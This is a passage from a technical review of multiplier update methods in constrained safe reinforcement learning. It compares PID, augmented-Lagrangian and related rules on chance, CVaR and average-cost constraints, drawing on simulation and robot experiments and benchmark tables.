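The factor k depends on the size of the violation. The main simulation used k = 0 for violations above 0.2, k = 0.3 for those between 0.05 and 0.2, and k = 1 for smaller violations or slack. The running sum therefore excludes large violations and counts moderate ones at a reduced rate, while the proportional term supplies the penalty.

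Suppose the required safe probability is 0.999 and the policy starts at 0.5. With K_P = 15, the proportional term immediately sets λ to about 7.5, while the running sum stays at zero. The sum can gain at most 0.06 per update, and a perfectly safe policy takes 60 updates to remove that gain. With an ordinary sum, removing the gain from the first update alone would take 499. Separation therefore greatly reduces the asymmetry between how fast the sum grows and how fast it shrinks, but doesn't eliminate it.

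It also makes the choice of K_P more important. If the proportional term cannot bring the violation below 0.2 by itself, the running sum never grows, and the penalty stays too weak however long training lasts.

Peng and colleagues tested SPIL on a car that earns reward for driving fast and close behind another car, whose speed varies randomly. The constraint requires the gap to stay above 2 metres for 40 steps, or four seconds, with a probability of at least 90% at one safety level and 99.9% at the other. They compared SPIL with dual ascent and with a penalty method that uses only the proportional term, training each method five times at each safety level.

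| Method | Gains | Required probability | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIL | K_P = 15, K_I = 0.6 | Met at both levels | No periodic oscillation |
| Dual ascent | K_I = 18 | Essentially met at both levels | Periodic at 90% |
| Weak penalty | K_P = 12 | Missed at both levels | None reported |
| Strong penalty | K_P = 80 | Missed at both levels | Rapid, especially at 90% |

SPIL also earned more reward than dual ascent at both levels. The weak penalty earned more than SPIL, but only by violating the constraint. Peng and colleagues chose the gains of SPIL and dual ascent by comparing results. In an earlier account of the method, *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Mu and colleagues (2021) also tried dual ascent with SPIL's integral gain of 0.6 and got very poor results. Neither the proportional nor the integral term therefore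 worked well alone at roughly the strength it has in SPIL.

To isolate the effect of integral separation, Peng and colleagues ran a separate test at 99.9%. They picked five random seeds whose initial policies were safe less than half the time, and trained each with and without separation. Without it, the running sum rose sharply, the policy soon became perfectly safe, and reward stayed low for a long time while the sum slowly fell. With separation, the policy met the constraint and earned more reward. The test confirms the predicted slow recovery, but because the seeds were chosen for their unsafe initial policies, it does not show how often the problem would arise with ordinary ones.

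### Sensitivity to gains and sampling

Peng and colleagues also varied the gains at the 90% level, again with five runs per setting. The table shows the results for K_P, with K_I fixed at 0.6.

| K_P | Safe probability | Cumulative reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 89.5 ± 0.1% | 22.3 |
| 7.5 | 90.2 ± 0.3% | 21.9 |
| 15 | 90.0 ± 1.8% | 23.0 |
| 30 | 91.6 ± 1.8% | 21.9 |
| 60 | 88.2 ± 6.6% | 21.5 |

The averages change little over a sixteenfold range of gains, although results at the largest gain vary far more between runs. Peng and colleagues conclude that SPIL is fairly insensitive to its settings, but this may not hold under tighter constraints. Six of the 13 settings they tried, including those for K_I and the separation factor, had average safe probabilities slightly below 90%. At the 90% level, a shortfall of one percentage point is minor because it raises the failure rate only from 10%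 to 11%. At 99.9%, the same shortfall would raise the failure rate from 0.1% to 1.1%, eleven times the limit.

SPIL also responds slowly to small violations of a tight constraint. If a policy fails with probability 0.002 when the limit is 0.001, the violation is only 0.001. The proportional term then adds 0.015 to λ, and the integral term adds 0.0006 per update, so raising λ by 0.5 takes about 800 updates. Integral separation doesn't affect this, because it acts only on large violations.

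Sampling conditions in these tests were unusually good because Peng and colleagues had a model of both cars and could simulate 4,096 runs per iteration. At the 99.9% limit, a batch of that size contains about four failures on average. Fewer than 2% of such batches contain none, compared with 61% in the earlier example with 500 runs.

Peng and colleagues also used the known model to compute the policy gradient. Instead of relying on the noisy score-based estimate, they replaced the safe-or-unsafe indicator with a smooth function of the gap and differentiated it through the equations of motion. Most of this gradient comes from runs that end up near the edge of safety, since a small change in the policy cannot alter the outcome of the others. At the 99.9% level, SPIL reached the required probability in about 250 iterations with this gradient, at least five times faster than with a version that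 did not use the model. SPIL's success therefore depends on a good gradient and a large batch as well as on its multiplier update, and it may not carry over to systems that developers cannot simulate without a lot of computation.

### The mobile-robot trial

Peng and colleagues then trained a policy for a wheeled robot that follows a straight path at 0.3 metres per second while avoiding a moving obstacle. They treated the robot and the obstacle as circles, each with a radius of 0.4 metres, and required their centres to stay more than 0.9 metres apart for 25 steps, or ten seconds, with at least 99% probability. They trained the policy entirely in simulation, using a simple motion model and noise levels chosen from experience. The robot located itself with a lidar, but the obstacle transmitted its current position and motion to the robot, so the trial did not test whether the robot could detect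 it.

One trained policy was tested on the real robot in five scenarios. In the first three, the obstacle moved without sudden turns or stops, and the robot went around it or waited for it to pass. In the other two, the operators steered the obstacle towards the robot or used it to block the way back to the path. The robot avoided it each time and returned to its route. Peng and colleagues report that it kept the required distance most of the time.

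Five successful trials cannot confirm a failure rate below 1%. A policy that failed in 20% of runs would have a 33% chance of passing five independent trials. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence would take 299 runs without a failure. Peng and colleagues did not run any other method on the robot, so the trials show that a policy trained with SPIL can work on real hardware, but not that SPIL works better than dual ascent there.

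The gains, K_P = 60 and K_I = 0.02, also differed greatly from those in the car simulation. At a steady violation of 0.1, the proportional term contributes 6 to λ, while the integral term takes 500 updates to contribute 1. The controller was therefore almost entirely proportional unless training was very long.

### A running sum that forgets

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, address the same build-up of past violations by replacing the sum with a weighted average:

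I ← I + w(Δ − I), with w between 0 and 1

If w = 0.1, the influence of an old violation shrinks by 10% per update, however tight the constraint is. After 22 updates it has fallen to a tenth of its original size, so the multiplier can recover quickly from a bad start.

However, the weighted average decays to zero when the violation is zero, whereas an ordinary running sum can hold λ at the positive value the policy still needs. If the correct multiplier is 1 and K_P + K_I = 0.1, the loop can settle only with a permanent violation of 10. Zhang and colleagues criticise purely proportional control for this kind of steady error, but their own rule has it too. Their printed algorithm also replaces the w(Δ − I) in their text's equation with w(Δ − I)⁺, so the average can rise but never fall, which would make recovery impossible.

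In an experiment on CarGoal1, a Safety Gym task, with a cost limit of 25, the weighted average met the constraint and earned a good reward. Proportional control earned little reward, while the ordinary PID rule often violated the constraint and gave erratic rewards. This comparison covers only one task. The agent also samples several actions at each step and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. In another test, increasing the number of sampled actions from one to ten reduced violations during training from 109 to 60. Choosing actions this way may keep the cost below its limit even with a small multiplier, which would hide the steady error.

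Zhang and colleagues use a critic that predicts the whole distribution of future cost, but their constraint limits only the mean. Their tests illustrate why a limit on average cost is not enough to control tail risk. They ran each method's final policy for 100 episodes. Three Lagrangian baselines with expected-cost constraints had median costs below the limit, but about half of their episodes were unsafe.

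### νPI and momentum

Sohrabi and colleagues tested a proportional-integral rule outside reinforcement learning, where they could measure constraints much more accurately. Their rule, νPI, smooths the violation e before the proportional term uses it:

ξ ← νξ + (1 − ν)e

λ ← λ₀ + κ_p ξ + κ_i × (the sum of all violations so far)

For inequality constraints, the algorithm also keeps λ non-negative. With κ_p = 0, νPI is dual ascent, and with ν = 0 it is the ordinary PI rule. With ν = 0 and κ_p = κ_i, it becomes the optimistic gradient method, an established way to damp oscillations in problems that minimise over one set of variables and maximise over another. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that Polyak and Nesterov momentum are also special cases of νPI.

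The table shows why a positive proportional gain helps, using κ_i = 1, κ_p = 4, ν = 0 and a previous violation of 10.

| Current violation | Change in λ with dual ascent | Change in λ with νPI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | +12 | +20 |
| 9 | +9 | +5 |
| 7 | +7 | −5 |

νPI raises the multiplier faster than dual ascent does when the violation grows, and more slowly when the violation shrinks slightly. When the violation shrinks a lot, νPI starts to lower the multiplier before the constraint is satisfied. Positive momentum has the opposite effect because it corresponds to a negative proportional gain, as shown earlier.

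Nesterov momentum never gives a positive proportional gain, whatever the sign of its coefficient. Polyak momentum does if its coefficient is negative, but the formulas of Sohrabi and colleagues imply that the proportional gain is then less than half the integral gain. A gain that small may provide too little damping for many problems.

Sohrabi and colleagues first trained a linear classifier on two classes from the small Iris dataset, with one constraint for each training example. After tuning every method, they found that only νPI converged to the correct multipliers, and only with a proportional gain κ_p of at least 1. Larger values of κ_p let it converge over a wider range of the integral gain κ_i. The practical benefit was limited, since every method that did not diverge classified all the examples correctly.

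The second task limited the size of ResNet-18, an image classifier, by requiring each layer to have at most 30% of its channels active on average. Sohrabi and colleagues averaged the results over five seeds.

| Multiplier update | Layer densities relative to the limit (percentage points) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dual ascent | 5.2 to 27.8 below | 84.1% |
| Polyak momentum, 0.3 | 2.3 to 26.3 below | 82.5% |
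| Polyak momentum, −0.5 | 7.9 to 26.5 below | 83.6% |
| Dual ascent with restarts | 0 to 1.2 above | 85.3% |
| νPI, κ_p = 8 | 1.7 below to 0.1 above | 86.2% |

Dual ascent and both kinds of momentum removed far more of the network than necessary, which corresponds to an overly conservative policy. Adding the proportional term, with the same gain for every layer, nearly eliminated this excess. In a related test with one limit for the whole network, increasing κ_p steadily reduced the overshoot, but when κ_p was too large, the network did not reach the limit by the end of training. This matches the oscillator model, in which too much damping slows the final approach.

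The third task trained an income classifier under ten fairness constraints, which required the same rate of positive predictions for every group. Dual ascent and νPI both reduced the largest violation from 20% to about 1.7%. With ν = 0.99, νPI did so faster and was 92.4% accurate, compared with 89% for dual ascent. The instability without smoothing, mentioned earlier, arose even though Sohrabi and colleagues updated the multipliers only once per pass through the data, using the exact violation over the whole training set. The tail risk of a policy in an unknown environment cannot be measured exactly like this. The fairness results support smoothing the proportional term, but they do not show how much smoothing a sampled tail constraint would need.

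### Controllers for CVaR constraints

A PID rule needs only a measured violation, so it could use CVaR instead of average cost. Recent CVaR methods have mostly kept dual ascent, including those of Zeng and Dixit, *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* and *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*.

*Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a single update for expected-cost, chance and CVaR constraints, with an added regularisation term ωλ. This term pulls the multiplier towards zero, much like the weighted average of Zhang and colleagues, and has a similar drawback. The multiplier settles where the violation equals ωλ, so with λ = 5 and ω = 0.0001, a chance constraint would have a lasting violation of 0.0005, which is half the permitted failure rate at ε = 0.001. The developer can tighten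 the limit to compensate.

Work on expected costs has continued to use PID controllers. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) uses one that smooths the proportional and derivative terms and guards against excessive growth of the running sum. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) applies the rule of Stooke and colleagues to a corrected estimate of average cost. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists updates based on active disturbance rejection control as a newer direction. This technique estimates the combined effect of unknown disturbances and compensates for it.

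None of these works tests a proportional or derivative term on CVaR. Tangri and Calliess's CPPO experiments are an indirect warning, since a stronger response to the current CVaR violation helped at first but eventually destabilised the multiplier.

Replacing average cost with CVaR in the Safety Gym set-up would also introduce a bias. With 13 runs per iteration and ε = 0.02, the tail contains about a quarter of a run, so the CVaR estimate is simply the highest cost in the batch. For exponentially distributed costs with mean 1, this estimate averages 3.2, while the true CVaR is 4.9. If d = 4, the policy violates its constraint, but the multiplier tends to fall. Smoothing the 13-run estimates would reduce their noise but leave their average at 3.2.

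Pooling the runs themselves before calculating CVaR would remove most of this bias. A window of 500 runs contains about ten tail runs at ε = 0.02, but it spans about 38 iterations, and its runs are on average 19 iterations old. If the policy changes substantially in that time, the controller responds to violations that the policy may already have corrected, and the delay cancels some of the proportional term's damping.

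## Experiments with augmented penalties and conservative cost estimates

A quadratic penalty on violations damps the multiplier's oscillations much as a proportional term does. The main experiments with such penalties limit average costs, and only one of the baselines uses a CVaR constraint. Some methods also deliberately overestimate the cost, which keeps the policy further inside its limit.

### The augmented Lagrangian for an inequality

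As before, v is the violation, which for an average cost is E[C(τ)] − d. Adding (c/2)v² to the Lagrangian would penalise slack as well as violations, because the square is positive in both cases. The usual remedy is to introduce an extra variable p ≥ 0 that absorbs the slack, which turns v ≤ 0 into v + p = 0. The augmented Lagrangian is then

L = −J(θ) + λ(v + p) + (c/2)(v + p)²

For a given policy, the value of p that minimises L is max(0, −v − λ/c). Substituting it gives

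L = −J(θ) + { max(0, λ + cv)² − λ² } / (2c)

The gradient of this expression is −∇J + max(0, λ + cv)∇v, so the effective weight on the cost gradient is max(0, λ + cv) instead of λ. The table shows this weight for d = 25, λ = 2 and c = 0.5.

| Average cost | Violation | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 8 | 6 |
| 25 | 0 | 2 |
| 23 | −2 | 1 |
| 21 or less | −4 or less | 0 |

The penalty begins at a cost of 21, which is λ/c below the limit. In *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Dai, Ji and colleagues consider this early start an advantage because the penalty can build up before the policy violates its constraint.

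One iteration estimates v, computes the effective weight, and moves the policy along ∇J − max(0, λ + cv)∇v. It then updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + cv)

In the classical method, each policy step fully minimizes L. At the minimum, the effective weight exactly balances reward against cost, and it becomes the new λ. As long as this weight is positive, the violation equals the change in λ divided by c. If λ is 1 too low, the policy exceeds its limit by about 10 when c = 0.1 and about 0.1 when c = 10.

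### Penalty strength with few runs

Even with exact measurements, a c that is too small gives little damping, and one that is too large makes the problem ill-conditioned. With sampling, c also multiplies the error in the estimated violation. In the earlier CVaR example, that error had a standard deviation of 4.4 units of cost. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, the policy is exactly at its limit and λ has its correct value of 1.

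| c | Error in λ + cv | Average effective weight | Batches with zero weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 1.0 | 1% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 41% |
| 10 | 44 | 18 | 49% |

The average weight is too high for large c because noise can raise the weight without bound but cannot push it below zero. The multiplier cannot fully compensate, since even with λ = 0 the average weight would be 1.8 at c = 1 and 17.6 at c = 10. The policy then settles inside its limit, with a margin the constraint does not require.

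Using the same batch for the violation and its gradient causes a further bias. Take a chance constraint with ε = 0.001, a policy that fails with probability p = 0.002, and N = 500. A batch without failures has a cost gradient of zero, so the penalty acts only in batches that contain failures, and those overstate the failure rate. As long as the weight stays positive, the quadratic part of the update averages

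c { (p − ε) + (1 − p)/N } ∇p

The first term in braces is the true violation of 0.001, and the second adds about 0.002, so the quadratic penalty is three times as strong as intended. Using separate batches for the two estimates would remove this bias, but each batch would have fewer runs.

### CAL and underestimated costs

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) combines the quadratic penalty with a conservative cost estimate. Its algorithm, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), learns off-policy, from stored runs of earlier policies as well as new ones. Off-policy learning needs fewer samples but makes the critic less accurate.

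The errors matter because the policy favors actions with a low estimated cost. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower estimate is 8 three times out of four, so it averages 9. The critic also learns from its own predictions for later states, which can compound the error. Wu and colleagues checked for this bias by running policies for 100 episodes and comparing measured costs with the critic's estimates. When they combined soft actor-critic (SAC), a common off-policy algorithm, with dual ascent, it severely underestimated costs and often violated the constraint.

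CAL trains several cost critics on the same data from different starting weights, and uses an upper bound on the cost:

upper bound = mean of the critics + k × their standard deviation

If four critics predict 18, 20, 22 and 24, the mean is 21 and the standard deviation is 2.2. The bound is 22.1 for k = 0.5 and 25.5 for k = 2. With a limit of 25, only the second bound would count as a violation. The policy and the multiplier both use this bound, and the augmented Lagrangian supplies the effective weight. CAL gives λ its own step size instead of using c.

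The bound shrinks the set of policies that CAL accepts, which can reduce reward. Wu and colleagues argue that the quadratic penalty gradually removes this loss. It damps oscillations, which keeps the policy near one local optimum, so new runs concentrate there. The critics then train on more relevant data, their estimates differ less, and the bound approaches the true cost. In tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and on the Safety Gym task PointButton2, the differences between the critics' estimates fell towards zero and the bound moved towards the measured cost.

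Early in training on PointButton2, however, the bound did not exceed the true cost. Wu and colleagues attribute this to sparse costs, which make the critics hard to train. This would also matter for tail risk, because if the stored runs contain no disaster, the critics may all predict similarly low costs, and the bound would add almost no margin. Even with plenty of data, the spread of the critics' predictions measures uncertainty about the average cost, not how much costs vary between runs. If a policy costs 100 in one run out of 100 and 0 in the rest, well-trained critics would all predict about 1. The bound would also approach 1, while the CVaR at ε = 0.01 is 100.

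### CAL's results and ablations

Wu and colleagues tested CAL on Safety Gym tasks, in which robots press buttons or push a box around obstacles, and on simulated robots with speed limits. The speed limits were half the speed that an unconstrained PPO policy reached after a million samples. They used six random seeds, with four critics for the speed tasks and six critics for Safety Gym. The off-policy baselines were SAC with a PID multiplier, WCSAC with a CVaR constraint at ε = 0.1, and CVPO, which uses an intermediate policy to separate the policy update from the multiplier.

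CAL outperformed these baselines on every task when samples were limited, and had fewer constraint violations during training. Wu and colleagues also trained five on-policy methods, which learn only from fresh runs, on 5 million samples each. CAL matched the best of these methods' rewards on each task with far fewer samples, except on several Safety Gym tasks where IPO got higher rewards. None of the five satisfied the constraint on every task.

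Two features of the comparison favour CAL. First, it made 20 policy updates per environment step on most tasks, more than most of the off-policy baselines. In an extra test on Hopper and PointButton2, more updates raised the baselines' rewards but did not help them satisfy the constraint. Second, the scoring uses average cost, whereas WCSAC enforces a stricter CVaR limit and so should earn somewhat less reward.

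The ablations change the two parts separately.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No upper bound (k = 0) | Many more violations; final policies exceed the limit on PointButton2 and CarButton1 |
| Large k | Lower cost, but also lower reward if k is too large |
| No quadratic penalty (c = 0) | Severe oscillations that harm both reward and safety |
| Large c | Fewer oscillations, but slower growth in reward |
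| Upper bound alone, with k much larger than CAL's 0.5 | More violations and larger cost oscillations than CAL |

The last row suggests that a bigger safety margin cannot replace damping. The right amount of damping varied widely between tasks. Wu and colleagues used c = 10 for most, but 100 for the four-legged Ant and 1,000 for the HalfCheetah and Humanoid robots.

Another experiment ran CAL on an advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers, each of which sets a target return on its spending. The policy sets bids and can change only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL brought in more than twice the payments of the best baseline, and its violation rate was 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the baselines. That rate is still far higher than a tail constraint permits.

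### Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization

APPO, the algorithm of Dai and colleagues, adds the same effective weight to PPO and clips the cost part of the policy update as well as the reward part. It multiplies c by a constant greater than 1 whenever a measure of constraint error exceeds 1/c, so no fixed c has to be chosen. Dai and colleagues prove that, for any c above some finite value, the augmented problem and the original one have the same optimal policies at each iteration.

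The experiments compared APPO with seven other methods on eight tasks. The table gives average reward, with average cost in brackets, for APPO and two multiplier-based baselines.

| Task | Cost limit | APPO | Dual ascent | PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Run | 103.12 | 1,062.9 (102.2) | 997.5 (80.9) | 1,038.6 (100.8) |
| Humanoid Run | 20.14 | 4,989.2 (18.8) | 4,953.5 (13.7) | 4,989.8 (16.6) |
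| Ball Circle | 3 | 768.1 (2.3) | 727.6 (2.7) | 761.1 (2.6) |
| Car Circle | 3 | 1,262.9 (2.1) | 1,239.5 (1.8) | 1,204.8 (2.1) |
| Point Goal | 25 | 23.6 (24.3) | 16.2 (22.2) | 11.3 (24.8) |
| Car Goal | 25 | 28.1 (18.5) | 28.1 (20.2) | 15.5 (24.2) |
| Point Button | 25 | 8.6 (20.4) | 6.6 (17.8) | 2.3 (20.1) |
| Car Button | 25 | 2.2 (23.9) | 1.8 (23.9) | 1.0 (20.7) |

Among methods whose average cost met the limit, APPO had the highest reward on six tasks, tied on Car Goal, and came within 0.6 of the PID method on Humanoid Run. Many of these leads are uncertain. On Car Button, the 95% intervals are ±2.4 for APPO's reward and ±52.3 for its cost, so its true average cost could be above 25.

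The evidence on stability is clearer. Dai and colleagues' plots for Ant Run show that under dual ascent, the multiplier lagged well behind the cost, and the cost swung around its limit. The PID rule reduced the lag, and APPO settled closest to the limit. APPO also settled at the limit when they changed the limit to 60 or 140.

The quadratic penalty cannot do this alone, because without a multiplier it leaves the same kind of permanent violation as purely proportional control.

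The rule for increasing c would be risky with a tail constraint. With c = 1, λ = 1 and the CVaR noise from before, a policy exactly at its limit would exceed the threshold by chance in 41% of batches. Each increase in c lowers the threshold, c never decreases, and the published algorithm sets no maximum for it, so noise alone could keep raising c.

### A guarantee for the final policy

Many convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods apply to a mixture of all the policies from training, but developers deploy the last one. If training alternates between policies with average costs of 5 and 45, the mixture meets a limit of 25, but the last policy may not. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, prove a convergence result for the last policy.

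The general theorem assumes a solver that nearly minimises the augmented Lagrangian in each round, with an error that shrinks as 1/t² in round t. Under this assumption, the last policy comes within δ of both the best reward and the constraint after O(1/δ²) rounds. The proof represents each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action. Reward and cost are linear in these frequencies, so the problem becomes a well-understood convex one.

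Lu and colleagues also supply a solver for problems small enough to store a separate probability for every state and action. It requires every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state, and it uses on the order of 1/δ⁶ gradient evaluations in total, so halving δ multiplies that number by up to 64. They obtain the same rate for log-linear policies, which score actions by weighted features, provided that the features can represent the required policies almost exactly.

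The theorems assume exact gradients and a limit on average cost. A chance constraint would fit this form if the state included the cost so far, because the probability of exceeding d could then be written as an average cost. But the solver assumes that a run can start in any state, and most of these enlarged states could never be starting states because every run starts with zero cost.

In a small grid world, the method converged without visible oscillation, while a standard Lagrangian method kept oscillating. Two earlier methods that regularise the policy and the multiplier also converged smoothly. On larger robot tasks, Lu and colleagues report performance comparable to PPO with dual ascent and to CPO, so the method's advantage there is more its theoretical basis than better results.

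### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier penalises cost equally everywhere, which can make a policy too cautious in safe places and too bold near hazards. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the expected future cost F(x) from each state x, using a neural network to supply a separate multiplier λ(x) for each state.

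Dual ascent becomes less stable with a network, because changing the weights for one state also changes the multipliers of others. Their method, ALaM, first computes a target for each sampled state,

target(x) = max(0, λ(x) + cF(x))

and then trains the network to match the targets. A tiny network with λ(x) = wx shows the difference. Suppose state 3 has a violation of 1, state 1 has none, and an ideal update would raise λ(3) by a and leave λ(1) alone. Averaged over the two states, a gradient step of size a raises λ(3) by 4.5a and λ(1) by 1.5a. Fitting the targets raises them by 0.9a and 0.3a. The spillover remains, but the update has roughly the intended size.

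ALaM converges to the correct multipliers if reward is concave and cost is convex in the policy, the network can represent any multiplier function, and each policy update finds the exact minimum. Neural network policies do not generally meet these conditions.

The experiments used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, five seeds and 4 million steps, with SAC as the base algorithm. ALaM raises c as APPO does, but by only 1% at a time and never above 5. Dual ascent oscillated strongly, whether the multiplier was a single value or a network. A PID multiplier and a version of APPO reduced the oscillations but often lowered reward. ALaM achieved low costs and high rewards. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the target fitting with gradient steps, oscillations increased, so the quadratic penalty was not enough by itself.

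Maps of the learned multipliers show that ALaM's network raised the penalty around obstacles, where the robot needs room to brake, as the robot sped up. At high speed, the network trained by dual ascent assigned a high penalty almost everywhere.

Limiting the expected future cost from every state is stricter than limiting the average cost over runs, but it is not a tail constraint. The limit in the experiments was 0.1, so a state would meet it even if 1% of runs from that state led to ten unsafe steps and the rest led to none.

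### Guidance towards safer actions

Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, stabilise training without a quadratic penalty. They reason that λ falls once the policy is safe, which lets reward push the policy back over the limit, so they add a second multiplier, μ, that never falls.

For each state in a training batch, the algorithm tries small random changes Δa to the policy's action. It selects the one with the lowest score, where the critic predicts the cost:

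0.1 × size of Δa + max(0, predicted cost − d)

Leaving the action unchanged is always one of the options. If a changed action is selected, the policy update pulls the policy towards it with strength μ, and μ increases. Otherwise the pull is zero and μ stays the same. The changed actions are only training targets, and the robot never executes them.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 100 evaluation episodes per seed. The table shows four tasks with a cost limit of 25 and gives standard deviations for the costs. All three methods use SAC.

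| Task | Dual ascent: reward, cost | PID: reward, cost | SGPC: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAnt | 1,331, 22.1 ± 32.9 | 1,618, 27.9 ± 42.3 | 2,886, 7.0 ± 8.7 |
| SafeWalker2d | 921, 27.1 ± 36.9 | 1,608, 17.1 ± 22.1 | 2,831, 1.5 ± 3.1 |
| SafePointGoal1 | 20.6, 21.3 ± 24.4 | 26.2, 26.5 ± 24.0 | 25.6, 12.6 ± 16.7 |
| SafePointButton1 | 32.6, 26.9 ± 46.7 | 33.2, 22.0 ± 27.4 | 29.4, 14.4 ± 19.6 |

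On the two walking tasks, SGPC had much lower costs and higher rewards. In an ablation on SafeWalker2d, removing the pull towards safer actions cut the reward from 2,831 to 861. But the benefit depends on the base algorithm. With TD3, another off-policy method, removing all guidance lowered the reward on the same task only from 2,851 to 2,655 and barely changed the cost.

Although the constraint concerns average cost, the standard deviations give some information about the tail. If they cover all 500 episodes, Cantelli's inequality implies that at most 1.7% of SGPC's SafeWalker2d episodes exceeded a cost of 25. On SafePointGoal1, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 64%, so many episodes could have exceeded the limit even though the average cost was half of it.

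### Chosen margins and overshooting multipliers

A policy may stay well inside its limit because the developer asked for a margin. CAL's k sets one, and Canary's strict Cantelli bound has the same effect. The policy may also stay there because the multiplier overshot and has not yet come down. The average cost is low in both cases, but a developer would reduce a chosen margin by changing a setting and an overshoot by improving the multiplier update.

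A policy can have a low cost without losing reward, so a low cost alone is not evidence of conservatism. On SafeHumanoid, SAC with dual ascent had an average cost of 0.5 under a limit of 25, yet its reward was within 2% of the highest of any method. The limit hardly mattered there, and the correct multiplier may be close to zero.

When the limit does matter, the most useful measurement is the estimate that the algorithm constrains. At the solution of a constrained problem, the multiplier can be positive only if the constraint is exactly at its limit. So if the estimate stays below the limit while the multiplier is positive, the multiplier is too high.

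| Measurement | Chosen margin | Overshooting multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Cost estimate used in training, such as CAL's upper bound | At the limit | Below the limit |
| Cost measured in fresh runs | Below the limit | Below the limit |
| Multiplier | Roughly steady | Falling from an earlier peak |
| Effect of lowering λ by hand | The training estimate exceeds its limit and λ rises again | Reward rises and the constraint still holds |
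| Effect of reducing the margin setting | Cost moves towards the limit | Little change until λ has fallen |

Wu and colleagues report the gap between CAL's upper bound and the measured cost, which shows how much of CAL's margin is deliberate. The multiplier plots help explain the margins of APPO's baselines. One baseline, dual ascent, finished Ant Run with a cost 22% below the limit and less reward than APPO. Its multiplier visibly lagged behind the cost, which suggests overshoot.

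A third possible explanation for SGPC's low costs is that its combined constraints are stricter than the original one. The original constraint limits the average cost, but the guidance acts on every sampled action with a predicted cost above d, even if the average is within the limit. Liu and colleagues prove that any policy meeting the combined constraints also meets the original one, but the reverse need not hold. This strictness can reduce reward. On SafePointGoal1 with a limit of 15, the SAC version of SGPC earned 19.4 at an average cost of 4.1, while TD3 with a PID multiplier earned 24.4 at a cost of 11.5. The base algorithms differ, so strictness may explain only part of the gap.

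For a tail constraint, these measurements can take thousands of fresh runs of a fixed policy. With a typical batch of 500 runs, an apparent margin of a few units of cost could be sampling error.

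## A cross-task benchmark of multiplier updates

Most of the experiments so far come from papers that propose a method and use rival update rules as baselines. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compare existing rules without proposing a new one. They train PPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Four are navigation tasks for a point robot, and the other four require a simulated robot to run within a speed limit. Every constraint limits the average cost.

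The benchmark consists of 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each. Of these, 2,000 fix λ in advance to map the trade-off between return and cost. The other 480 compare a fixed λ, dual ascent and a PID rule at two cost limits per task, with ten seeds each.

### Return–cost trade-off curves

For each task, Spoor and colleagues trained policies with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, each about 21% larger than the last. They averaged return and cost over the final 5% of training and plotted one against the other. The resulting curve approximates the highest return available at each level of cost.

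The slope of the curve is the extra return gained by allowing one more unit of cost. Tightening the limit from 25 to 20 loses about 10 units of return if the slope is 2, but only 0.5 if the slope is 0.1. A limit is therefore restrictive where the curve is steep, whatever the limit's numerical value. In theory, the slope at the limit is also the correct multiplier. Training with a fixed λ maximises return minus λ times cost, and accepting more cost increases this objective only while the slope exceeds λ.

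The curves differ greatly in shape. On PointCircle1, Spoor and colleagues found that the curve is steep below a cost of about 20 and much flatter above it. On PointButton1, the slope is roughly constant. On Hopper, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

A nearly straight curve makes a fixed λ hard to use, because almost every point has the same slope and a small change in λ can move the policy from one end to the other. The true curve for average costs cannot become steeper as cost rises, because a developer could pick one of two policies at random before each run and get an average return and cost on the straight line between them. The second steep section of the Hopper curve must therefore come from imperfect training, differences between seeds or the smoothing that Spoor and colleagues applied.

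Spoor and colleagues also rescale the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, so their λ is not the slope in its original units. With exact gradients, the two gradients could cancel only at λ = 1. Noise lengthens the measured gradients, which lets training settle at intermediate costs with other values of λ, but the right value then depends on the noise as well as the task.

### Results at two cost limits

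The table shows the average cost at the end of training, with standard deviations. The last column shows the method with the highest return among those whose average cost met the limit.

| Task | Limit | Fixed λ | Dual ascent | PID | Best within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 10 | 3.9 ± 2.6 | 9.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 4.0 | Fixed λ |
| PointCircle1 | 25 | 4.8 ± 3.9 | 19.9 ± 7.7 | 23.4 ± 6.6 | PID |
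| PointGoal1 | 10 | 8.5 ± 4.8 | 9.1 ± 2.5 | 27.5 ± 2.1 | Dual ascent |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 25.5 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 0.6 | 30.8 ± 2.0 | None |
| PointButton1 | 10 | 11.4 ± 2.1 | 7.8 ± 1.5 | 15.6 ± 4.3 | Dual ascent |
| PointButton1 | 25 | 14.1 ± 4.9 | 26.7 ± 2.3 | 24.9 ± 8.4 | PID |
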